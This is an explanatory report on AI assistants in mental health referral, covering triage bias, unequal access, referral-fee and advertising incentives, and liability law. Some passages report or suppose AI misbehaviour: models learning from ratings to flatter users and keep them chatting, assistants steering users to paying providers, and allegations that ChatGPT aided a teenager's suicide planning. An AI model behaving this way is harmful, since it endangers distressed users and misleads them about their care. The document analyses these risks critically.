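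Wording can push advice the other way. In *The Medium is the Message*, also from 2025, Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or colourful language to patients' messages. The four models they tested became about 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients look after themselves at home. People with limited English or little typing practice write this way more often, and someone who has barely slept for weeks might too.

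The study of ChatGPT Health described earlier found that patients' race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect on how it triaged them. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the confidence intervals were wide enough to include differences that would matter to patients. The study had only 64 answers to emergencies. If these were split evenly between two races, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so ChatGPT Health could have missed many more emergencies in one group without the researchers noticing.

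There is little psychiatric evidence of this kind. Flathers and colleagues varied who seemed to be asking, and patients and relatives got simpler advice. Their test had no answer key, so it can't show whether that advice was worse.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* reports that software that looks for depression in social media posts performed poorly for Black people. Frequent use of "I" was associated with depression in white people but not in Black people. If the classifiers that trigger helpline banners had the same flaw, some Black users in distress would see no banner. Companies could check for this by publishing how often their classifiers miss distress in different groups.

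An algorithm can also be biased because of what it predicts. Gilbert and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences cite a widely used US algorithm that predicted patients' future health costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so less money was spent on their treatment, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. An intake system that learned from past use of therapy could repeat this mistake by treating people who couldn't get therapy as people who didn't need it.

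### Will poorer people get AI and richer people get clinicians?

Many critics fear a two-tier system, in which AI becomes the only mental health care poorer people can get while richer people still see clinicians. Gilbert warns that self-care with AI may become a way of managing demand, whether or not anyone intends it.

Surveys find heavier use among people who have trouble getting care. The KFF poll described earlier found this among uninsured adults, and Gilbert adds that 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had asked AI for mental health advice, compared with 12% of white adults. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, by contrast, reports that older people, ethnic minorities and people on low incomes tend to trust and use digital tools less. Both findings could be true if people who would not choose a mental health app still use a free chatbot when they can't get anything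 else.

The usual reply is that these people would otherwise get no care. Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the mental health chatbot Woebot, argues in the Academy's publication that critics should compare AI with today's system, which already has biased clinicians and large gaps in access. She reports that when Woebot worked with a New Jersey health provider, patients followed up with the chatbot about four times as often as patients usually completed a referral to behavioural care. But opening an app is much easier than getting to a therapist's office, so the comparison provides little evidence about which patients got better. Companies can also withdraw a chatbot, and Gilbert notes that Woebot is no longer on the market.

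The reply works only if AI is better than nothing, which the Wysa trial couldn't establish. Gilbert describes a more encouraging 2026 study in which depressive symptoms fell more among people who used either ChatGPT or a chatbot built for mental health than in a control group, although many people stopped using the purpose-built one. It is therefore uncertain how much an AI chatbot helps someone who has no other care.

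The case for AI also depends on there being no other care, and that can change. A rural county with no psychologist may gain from a chatbot today. But if the health plan then decides it no longer needs to recruit a psychologist, residents could be worse off in five years than they would have been without the chatbot. Arthur Kleinman, another contributor to the Academy's publication, expects businesses to argue that bots are cheaper and can replace people, and he accepts AI only where it adds to human care. At Kaiser, the union alleges that software and clerks have taken over work that therapists used to do, which would mean that the alternative there was a therapist.

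*Stepped care* is a form of two-tier care that could help poorer patients. People with milder problems start with a less intensive treatment, and those who need more move up to a clinician. Kacie Kelly, who also contributed to the publication, suggests that AI could help identify the milder cases and free clinicians for the others. This would be fair if people moved up according to need, but not if they moved up only when they could pay. To show which is happening, a service would need to publish how many people at each income level start with AI, how many later see a clinician, and how long that takes.

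### People who can't or don't describe their illness well

A questionnaire works only if people can reach it, read it and answer it accurately. Sin points out that those least likely to refer themselves online include people with severe symptoms, people in poverty and people without the skills or means to use the internet. The Limbic study counted referrals, so it could not count people who never opened the website.

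Trials tend to leave out the same people. The Wysa trial listed on MedPath as *Real-world investigation of the use of a mental health chatbot app* required participants to have a suitable phone, an email address and confidence in speaking and understanding English. Those conditions were sensible for testing an app in English, but a clinic can't learn from the trial how well the app would serve a recent immigrant who speaks little English, or an older patient who has never used a smartphone. Some barriers are easier to remove than others. Wysa added voice notes to a youth programme in India for users who had trouble reading, but voice notes wouldn't help someone who shares a bedroom and has nowhere private to speak.

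Severe mental illness doesn't always keep people offline. Gilbert cites a 2023 survey of people with psychosis in which 90% owned a smartphone and 88% were willing to try a mental health app. But severe illness can make online services harder to use, for example by impairing memory and concentration.

Mental illness can make people unaware of their symptoms. Kaiser's e-visit tells patients with psychotic symptoms to phone a clinic instead, but someone who believes the neighbours are broadcasting their thoughts may not recognise this as a symptom. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 don't screen for psychosis, so that person could complete both and get a recommendation meant for mild anxiety. Depressed people often play down how bad things are, as Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters. A therapist on the phone might notice slow or pressured speech, which a multiple-choice form can't detect.

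People who are embarrassed about their symptoms may be more honest with a chatbot than with a therapist. Rollwage and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients reported more severe symptoms to digital tools, perhaps because nobody was there to judge them. But a chatbot may get worse answers than a therapist would from people who don't know that they are ill. A service could use both chatbots and clinicians by letting people start online, then having a clinician phone anyone whose answers conflict or who leaves questions blank. With the patient's agreement, the clinician could also speak to a relative, much as Kaiser's triage therapists used to ask parents about changes in a child's sleep, appetite and behaviour.

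## Could a company steer people toward the care that pays it?

Yes, and some of the payments already exist. By December 2026, several assistants could book appointments through Zocdoc, a US company that charges clinicians for new patients. These bookings can also earn revenue for the AI companies whose software makes them. There seems to be no documented case of a general-purpose assistant recommending a mental health provider in return for payment. But outsiders would struggle to detect one, because a user who gets one therapist's name doesn't learn who else the assistant could have recommended.

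### Ways to profit from a referral, or from none

Suppose Dana tells her assistant that she wants to see someone about her sleep and mood. A therapy practice could pay the AI company for an advert, for a higher place in a list or for each booking. A booking fee steers Dana only if it affects which therapists the assistant recommends. Free services such as the 988 crisis line, a public clinic or a volunteer support group pay nothing, so an assistant built to maximise fees would rarely mention them, even to someone without insurance.

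The company could also favour its own service. In August 2025, OpenAI suggested a network of licensed therapists, which it said would take time to get right. If OpenAI took a share of each session's fee, it would lose that income whenever ChatGPT sent a user to an outside therapist. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) analyses a monopolist that recommends its own "experience good", a product whose quality people learn only by using it. The paper identifies conditions under which the firm recommends purchases that do more harm than good overall.

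A company can also profit from not referring people to care. If Dana talks to the assistant every night instead of seeing a therapist, she may be more likely to renew her subscription or use the app for other things. OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. Its rules also keep adverts out of such conversations, and each extra message from a subscriber on a flat fee adds to its computing costs, so its direct gain would be small and any profit would have to come from users forming a habit.

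A company could do this without intending to. If it trains its model on users' ratings, and users rate a soothing reply above one that tells them to phone a clinic, the model will learn to suggest clinics less often. The chatbot user who went to bed annoyed after repeated advice to call a helpline would probably have given that advice a low rating.

A company that collects referral fees can profit from sending Dana to a therapist she may not need, and a company that makes money from continued use can profit from keeping her in the chat. A company with both incentives might book appointments for people with good insurance and keep everyone else in the chat.

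### How large would the fee have to be?

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models an adviser who knows better than the customer which of two products suits the customer. Each seller can pay the adviser a commission. The adviser loses something when the customer buys the wrong product, perhaps through a fine, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The adviser therefore recommends the wrong product only if the extra commission outweighs that loss.

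Suppose provider A helps 70% of people like Dana and provider B helps 55%. Each percentage point of success earns the platform one unit of future trust, because people who get better come back and tell their friends. Recommending A therefore earns 15 more units than recommending B. If A pays nothing, the platform does better by recommending B once B's fee is worth more than 15 units. If A pays 4, B has to pay more than 19.

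This assumes that users notice the whole difference in quality and hold the platform responsible for it. If they notice only some of it, the platform loses less trust and B can pay less:

| Share of the difference that users notice | Fee B must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15 units |
| 50% | 7.5 units |
| 20% | 3 units |
| 0% | 0 |

At 20%, a fee of 5 units leaves the platform 2 units better off for each person it sends to B. If it sends 100 people to B, it gains 200 units, and 15 fewer people get better.

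In therapy, the share that users notice is probably low. Three in ten of A's patients don't improve either, so someone who fails to improve with B can't tell whether A would have helped, and may blame the illness or themselves. A researcher would need results from about 160 patients of each provider to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between improvement rates of 70% and 55%. Dana couldn't collect those results, but a platform could if it followed up its referrals.

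Inderst and Ottaviani find that when two sellers have equal costs, their commissions cancel out and the adviser still recommends the better match. I doubt this would protect Dana. A good therapist with a full list has no reason to pay for more patients, and a public clinic may have no budget for it. An online therapy company with hundreds of open slots has both the reason and the money. But a therapist who pays for patients probably has room for them, which is useful to know when so many others are full.

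Telling Dana about the fee might help. In the model, disclosure always reduces commissions, because a customer who sees a large one will pay less for the recommended product. Inderst and Ottaviani show that this improves the outcome when the adviser cares little about whether the product suits the customer, but can backfire when the adviser already cares a lot, because it can take business from the seller with lower costs. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* quotes a similar view, that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter. A platform whose users can't judge therapy is close to that situation. But the model assumes that customers draw the right conclusion from what they are told, and Dana, who has barely slept for weeks, may not.

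### Sending people to the wrong place first

A platform can also profit by making people search for longer. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (working paper 2007, final version 2011), Hagiu and Jullien consider a platform that knows which of two stores each customer would prefer and earns money from each visit. They call it search diversion when the platform sends some customers to the less suitable store first. Shopping malls do something similar when they put the most popular stores far apart, so that people walk past the others.

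Suppose 1,000 people ask a platform for a therapist, and the platform earns 10 units for each first appointment with a therapist. If everyone goes straight to a suitable therapist, it earns 10,000. If it first sends 300 of them to a less suitable therapist, and all 300 then switch to a suitable one, there are 1,300 first appointments and it earns 13,000. Diverting people earns the platform more unless it drives away more than about 23% of users.

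Shoppers diverted in a mall lose a few minutes, but if Dana is diverted while seeking therapy, she might have to pay a bill, lose several weeks and go through a painful conversation with a stranger. After that, she might not try again. The model leaves out this most serious possibility for the 300.

Hagiu and Jullien also point out that the platform would still want to make each visit as easy as possible, because easier visits bring more of them. A quick, pleasant booking process is therefore no evidence that the recommendation was neutral. In their working paper, they add that a platform may also want to keep less popular stores from leaving by sending them business. If OpenAI built a therapist network, it might want to give every therapist enough patients to stay, even those who were a poor match for the people asking.

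In a later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien find that platforms have a weaker incentive to divert users when they charge them for access. People using a free assistant may therefore be at greater risk than subscribers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit in which Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 adverts. Accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to get adverts, regardless of the race associated with them. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so they would be about a third lower for an account associated with $20,000 more. The audit covered adverts rather than recommendations of therapists, so it doesn't show that poorer users get worse referrals.

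### Addiction treatment and BetterHelp

The closest precedent is addiction treatment in the United States. In the 2010s, marketing companies ran websites and phone lines that looked like neutral advice services, then sold the callers to treatment centres as "leads". A caller with good insurance could bring a centre a lot of money, and a desperate parent had little chance of knowing whether the person on the phone was a counsellor or a salesperson.

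In September 2017, after journalists reported on these practices, Google restricted adverts on US searches for addiction treatment. It began accepting them again in 2018 from providers that passed an outside company's checks. Google had sold the phone lines adverts at the top of the results page, though it had not set up the lines itself. An AI company that sold recommendations would have more influence, because a search page also shows other results below the advert.

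Congress responded in 2018 with the Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act, which makes it a crime to pay or accept a fee for referring someone to a recovery home, an addiction treatment facility or a laboratory. It covers patients with private or public insurance. The older Anti-Kickback Statute covers every kind of care, but only when a federal health programme could pay for it. A fee for sending a privately insured person to an ordinary therapist for depression would generally fall outside both laws, though some states have broader bans.

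BetterHelp, an online therapy company, shows another way to make money from people looking for care. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep users' health information private and then shared data about them with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. A 2023 order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million and stop sharing health data for advertising. The company did not admit wrongdoing. The case concerned information about who is looking for therapy, which would make steering people between therapists more profitable, although the case wasn't about steering. An assistant may also have learned why a person is looking for therapy.

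### Booking an appointment through an assistant

Zocdoc runs a website where patients find and book clinicians, including therapists. In October 2026 it opened its system to AI agents, which its chief executive called a "contrarian move" because much of the industry was wary of them (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). On 29 October, Zocdoc (2026) announced a partnership with Instinct, a startup's personal agent. *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse* (Pennic, 2026) reported on 3 December that Meta's agent could also book appointments and, for some patients, check how much of a bill they would have to pay themselves. Google's Gemini and Amazon's health assistant are also partners.

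Zocdoc told Pennic that bookings by AI agents had doubled roughly every 12 days since early September. Over three months, that is more than hundredfold growth, but Zocdoc gave no totals, and the starting number may have been tiny. It also did not say how many of the bookings were for mental health care.

Zocdoc's chief executive, Kharraz (2026), wrote in *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* that providers pay Zocdoc a fee when it brings them a new patient, including through an AI agent, and that it "can also generate revenue for eligible agent partners". Kharraz considers everyone's incentives aligned. They do all gain when Dana gets an appointment, but not equally from every appointment. Zocdoc says the fee varies by specialty and location. Kharraz didn't name the partners that earn money or explain how Zocdoc calculates their share.

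The US health department's inspector general has examined Zocdoc's fees twice. According to *OIG Again Concludes That Online Health Care Provider Marketplace Does Not Violate*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the inspector general found that the fees implicated the Anti-Kickback Statute but chose not to impose sanctions. Zocdoc set its fees in advance at fair market value, provided no care itself and did not rank clinicians by how much they paid. An AI company that recommended its own therapist network would lack one of these safeguards, because it would be providing care itself.

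Money still affects which clinicians people see on Zocdoc. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, another law firm, clinicians can bid for sponsored places above or beside the ordinary results. They can also cap their monthly spending on new patients. In the arrangement the inspector general reviewed in 2023, a clinician who reached the cap disappeared from the results until the end of the month. Zocdoc proposed to keep showing such clinicians to people with federal insurance and to people who hadn't given their insurance details, though new patients still couldn't book them. A therapist with a free hour on Thursday could be missing from Dana's results because the practice had reached its monthly cap.

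Both opinions also came before AI agents began booking in large numbers. Suppose Zocdoc gives an agent ten therapists in a neutral order, and the agent names one. Zocdoc's ranking rules don't determine that choice, or whether the agent also mentions a free clinic that Zocdoc doesn't list.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in February 2026 for some American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that they would not appear near health or mental health topics, or be shown to users OpenAI predicted were under 18. OpenAI has since loosened its rules, which changed four times between March and August according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). The same article reports that in April OpenAI stopped blocking adverts by default in conversations about medical advice. Some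 health companies can now advertise if they pass a manual review.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* still bars adverts from conversations about significant mental health distress involving a specific person, as well as grief, loneliness and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. This fairly broad rule removes one obvious reason to encourage dependence, but it works only if the system recognises the distress. If it misses Dana's remark about her family, an advert could follow. Someone who asks in general terms how therapy works may also be asking about themselves without mentioning any distress.

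OpenAI also promises "answer independence", meaning that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. But a booking fee isn't an advert, so a company could keep that promise and still earn more from some recommendations than from others. ChatGPT is not among the Zocdoc partners that Pennic names. A clearer commitment would cover every payment that depends on which provider a user chooses.

### When every assistant names the same few therapists

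People can end up at the wrong provider even if nobody pays for referrals. An assistant that relies on web pages will tend to name therapists with detailed websites and many reviews. In a town with 40 therapists, 300 people a year might ask an assistant for a name, and it might always suggest the same three. If each of the three can take 20 new patients a year, 240 people will find them full, while some of the other 37 therapists have openings. Friends' recommendations would vary more, because different people know different therapists.

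Asking a second assistant may not help if both use the same booking network. Zocdoc lists more than 200,000 providers across all specialties, and any of them can appear in every partner's product without extra work. This is convenient for therapists on Zocdoc but makes it harder for patients to find the rest. Pennic cites an eMarketer figure that 36% of patients looking for a doctor said AI had influenced their choice, so therapists who don't appear in assistants' answers could lose many patients.

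Some providers will pay marketers to help them get noticed by AI assistants, without paying the AI company anything. Search Engine Journal has advertised an event for marketers on how ChatGPT and Gemini choose a single local business to recommend. A chain of clinics can afford this kind of marketing more easily than a therapist who works alone.

Live information about openings would reduce the crowding, since therapists with no openings would drop out of the results. An assistant could also choose at random among therapists who suit Dana equally well, or show her several. Neither would cost much, but a company would first have to notice the crowding, which no single conversation would reveal.

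### What might prevent steering?

Competition is one check, because users can switch to another assistant in a minute. Quartz reported that Anthropic was marketing Claude as free of adverts when OpenAI started showing them. But people may not leave over advertising. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 users of AI answer services said they would keep using free versions that carried adverts. They might object more strongly to a paid recommendation of a therapist, but they might not find out about it.

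Reputation could matter even when users can't judge quality, because employees can leak documents and journalists can investigate. In the example above, where users notice 20% of the difference, B's fee has to exceed only 3 units for steering to be profitable. If there is also a 1% chance of a scandal that would cost the platform 1,000 units for each user it had sent to B, the expected loss rises by 10 and the fee has to exceed 13. For a company with more than a billion users, fees from therapists may be too small to justify that risk. The threat of scandal protects users better against deliberate steering, which leaves contracts and emails behind, than against a model that has learned from ratings to keep people talking.

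The best argument for booking through assistants is that the alternatives are bad. Many therapists in insurers' directories are unreachable or full, whereas Zocdoc confirms each appointment on the clinician's own calendar. It says its appointments typically take place within 24 to 72 hours of booking, although that figure covers all kinds of care. Suppose Dana has only a 50% chance of getting an appointment with provider A. Her chance of getting better through A is then 35%, compared with 55% if she can see B this week. A recommendation that favours B because of a fee could still leave her better off than an impartial recommendation of a provider she can't reach.

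But a company can offer reliable booking without letting fees affect its recommendations. It could charge every provider the same amount, hide the fees from the system that chooses, and include free services in the results. Researchers could test whether fees still affect the recommendations, much as Lurie and colleagues tested the adverts. They could have simulated users describe the same problem in the same town, then compare the therapists the assistant names with what each therapist pays. The company would have to disclose the payments, because conversations alone can't show whether the assistant named a therapist because of a fee or a good website.

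## Who answers for a wrong or missing referral?

Suppose Dana's assistant rewrites her email but misses the remark about her family and doesn't suggest anyone she could call. Ten days later she attempts suicide and survives with lasting injuries. A therapist who ignored the same remark from a patient could face a malpractice claim and an investigation by the licensing board. American law is unsettled on whether an AI company owes Dana a similar duty. Most current lawsuits may not settle the question, because they mainly allege that chatbots caused harm, not that they failed to refer users to care.

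### Five parties and one missing referral

The developer trained the model and chose its referral threshold. Only the developer could find out whether the model misses similar remarks in thousands of other conversations.

Dana may have been using another company's app, built on the developer's model. In KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, founders of small therapy apps said they worried about importing a model's safety flaws. An app maker can add its own crisis banner, and it may know more about its users than the developer does. Under a California law that took effect in 2026, neither company can defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) lists the law among several AI laws the governor signed in the same week.

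The local crisis line never heard from Dana, so it did nothing wrong. If the assistant had sent her there and nobody had answered, whoever funds the line would be at least partly at fault. Dana's family doctor, if she has one, couldn't have known about a message she sent to a chatbot.

Dana herself could have asked for help. California juries can divide fault by percentage, so if a jury found that she lost $1 million and was 20% at fault, she would get $800,000. But hopelessness and shame are often part of the illness, and they keep people from asking for help.

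### What a clinician owes and a friend does not

A clinician's duty begins when they take someone on as a patient. They must act as a reasonably careful clinician would, which includes asking about suicidal thoughts, assessing the risk and arranging suitable care. They don't guarantee the outcome. A patient who sues must show both that the care fell below this standard and that better care would probably have prevented the harm.

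A friend has no legal duty to refer someone to a professional. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court considered whether church pastors, whose role falls between a friend's and a therapist's, have that duty. A 24-year-old man had died by suicide after pastors counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no legal duty to refer. It feared that such a duty would discourage counselling, and that people at risk would stop confiding in anyone if doing so might lead to involuntary commitment.

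OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT resembles the pastors more than a psychiatrist, though the pastors didn't advise a billion people or run software that looks for signs of suicide. American courts can also hold someone liable for carelessly performing a protective task they took on voluntarily, especially if another person relied on it. A parent who trusted ChatGPT's alerts could make that argument more easily than Dana, who may never have heard of its safety features. An awkward result of this rule is that a company faces less liability if it promises no protection.

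### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in 2025 at 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

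OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Insurance Journal reported that the company argued in a court filing that Raine had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Raine had also told ChatGPT that people he turned to had ignored him. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for breaking its terms of use when he had talked to ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to work. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively.

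If the count of 100 is right, the assistant repeatedly referred Raine for help. His family alleges that it also helped him prepare for his death. A jury would have to look beyond the number of referrals and decide how much a referral matters when the rest of the conversation works against it.

In February 2026 a judge combined 12 death and injury cases against OpenAI, including Raine, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. By December there were 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Lawyers had told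 the judge in July to expect 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thought the litigation could last for years. This isn't a class action, so each family still has to prove its own case.

Liability depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but someone harmed by a service normally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), but the families argue that their claims concern design choices. One of California's tests for a defective design weighs the design's risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. Under that test, OpenAI could present evidence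 that a lower referral threshold would have produced too many false alarms. Unnecessary referrals would otherwise hardly come up in these cases, because people don't sue over them.

The complaints mostly allege harmful acts. Four of the first cases rely on California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. If those families win on that ground, the rulings will do little to settle who is liable when an assistant was merely unhelpful. The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, is closer to one about a missing referral, because his family also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue, as it did about Raine, that the danger existed before he used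 the chatbot.

The lawsuit most like Dana's case concerns physical illness. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it planned changes to her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A court that accepted that theory might hold the chatbot to something like a clinician's standard, but the theory is harder to apply to an assistant that never mentions a doctor than to one that designs a treatment.

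Other plaintiffs want companies to warn third parties. Therapists in California must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens, a duty that grew out of the 1976 *Tarasoff* case. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in British Columbia have filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

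AI companies have also tried a free-speech defence. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech, the Daily Journal reported. The law professor Ryan Calo told the newspaper that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, doesn't protect OpenAI either, because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output. KFF Health News reports that Character.AI and Google have been settling wrongful-death suits, which compensates the families but leaves these legal questions undecided.

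State governments have taken a different approach. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, including to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state making this argument needs to show that the product didn't do what the company told people it did, but not that OpenAI owed a particular user a referral. Tests showing missed banners and failed parent alerts would be useful evidence.

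### Which laws require a referral?

Some laws now require one directly, though generally only to a crisis service:

| Law or rule | What it means for referrals | Does it cover a general-purpose assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | The operator must have a protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | Probably |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | The operator must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service, or face penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Unclear, because it covers systems designed to simulate a relationship |
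| Illinois's therapy law, in force since August 2025 | None required, but AI may not provide therapy or make treatment decisions on its own | Mainly if the company offers it as therapy |
| Washington's and Oregon's companion laws, passed in 2026 | Crisis protocols similar to California's, from January 2027 | Depends on how courts read the definitions |
| US medical device rules | None required, but makers of riskier devices need evidence of safety and effectiveness | Only if the company intends a medical use |
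| EU AI Act | High-risk duties, such as human oversight, for systems that triage emergency patients | Only if the provider intends that use |

Dana's most direct claim would be under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations, and ChatGPT can do both. The law exempts bots used "only" for productivity, but ChatGPT has other uses, even though Dana was using it to write an email. In its defense, OpenAI could cite a California Legislature analysis of the bill that contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions.

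Even if the law applies, Dana might lose. The duty to refer arises when a user "expresses suicidal ideation", and a court might find her remark too ambiguous. The law also requires a protocol, and it is unclear whether a reasonable protocol that misses one case violates it. If she had described months of depression without any suicidal thoughts, SB 243 wouldn't have required the assistant to mention a clinician.

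Britain's main online safety law, the Online Safety Act, may not cover every chatbot. According to Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), the government minister Liz Kendall told MPs in December 2025 that her understanding was that some were not covered. The charity wants the government to close that gap and to shorten the waits for care that drive people to chatbots.

### Does "intended purpose" exempt general assistants?

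In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from advertising and design as well as from labels. It doesn't regulate many low-risk wellness products, such as apps for managing everyday stress. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the agency had not authorised any. A spokesperson for the health department told KFF Health News that AI-based products must meet the FDA's requirements for safety and effectiveness, but that doesn't settle which products count as devices.

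Under the EU AI Act, too, a system's risk category depends first on the use its provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A model sold to hospitals to rank psychiatric emergencies falls in the high-risk category, but the same model offered to the public as a general assistant doesn't, even if far more people ask it whether they need an emergency department. A hospital that started using the general assistant to triage its emergency patients could take on the provider's legal duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them until December 2027.

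It makes sense to consider a product's intended purpose, because otherwise a search engine or a notebook app could become a medical device whenever someone typed a symptom into it. But OpenAI itself estimates how many users show signs of suicidal intent, and it launched a version of ChatGPT for health questions. A disclaimer of medical intent would therefore reflect how ChatGPT is marketed more than how people use it. SB 243 suggests a compromise in which lawmakers regulate one function, such as crisis referral, wherever it appears, without making the whole assistant a medical device. They could extend this to less urgent care, but they would then need a standard for cases on which clinicians often disagree.

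### Counting referrals and checking errors

From July 2027, SB 243 requires each operator to report how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous year, and California will publish the data. Bass, Berry & Sims expect operators to need new logging systems and perhaps new contracts with their suppliers. The cost should be small for a large company. The numbers could help crisis lines plan, especially if companies broke them down by month and state, which the law doesn't require.

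They won't show whether the referrals were right. Suppose two companies each report 100,000 referrals:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who needed a referral | 110,000 | 400,000 |
| Of those, users who got one | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Users referred unnecessarily | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 50% |

Their reports to California would be identical. An earlier version of the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, would have required regular outside audits and a count of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts, but the final law requires neither.

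An audit would need to check for both wrong and missed referrals, and missed ones are much harder to find. Reviewers can sample the banners that appeared and judge whether each was warranted. To find missed referrals, they have to read conversations in which no banner appeared. If one in 1,000 of those should have led to a referral, finding 100 misses would mean reading about 100,000 conversations, which would take some 3,300 hours at two minutes each. Nearly all of those conversations would belong to people who had no reason to expect a stranger to read their chats. A second, more sensitive classifier could pick out the conversations most likely to be misses, but it might miss the same kinds of cases as the first.

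Simulated users avoid the privacy problem and cost less. Regulators could start with tests like those by Weilnhammer and colleagues, which measure both under-triage and over-triage. But in the trial by Bean and colleagues, results with simulated patients only weakly predicted results with real people, so auditors would still need some real conversations, perhaps from users who agreed to share them.

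### Getting people to someone with time for them

A referral can be correct and still lead to a full clinic. Live capacity data would help, because if each service published its next opening, the assistant could suggest places that can see Dana soon. Zocdoc's calendar bookings show that the technology works, but a small public clinic would need staff time or new software to keep its entry current. Insurers' directories are a warning, because they are full of errors even though insurers had the money, and often a legal duty, to maintain them. A penalty for stale entries might help, but it should fall on the company that runs the directory, not on a small clinic.

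A warm handoff is meant to keep people from dropping out between a recommendation and a first contact. With Dana's permission, the assistant could open a chat with a counsellor and pass on a summary she has approved. The best evidence comes from hospitals. Barbara Stanley, Gregory Brown and colleagues (2018) studied suicidal patients at US veterans' emergency departments. They compared patients who got a safety plan and follow-up phone calls with patients at other departments who got usual care. About 3% of the first group showed suicidal behaviour over the next six months, compared with about 5% of the second, and the first group had more than twice the odds of attending a mental health appointment. The study wasn't randomised, and its patients had already reached a hospital. It isn't known whether a handoff from a chatbot would work as well, and each successful handoff would add to counsellors'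 workload.

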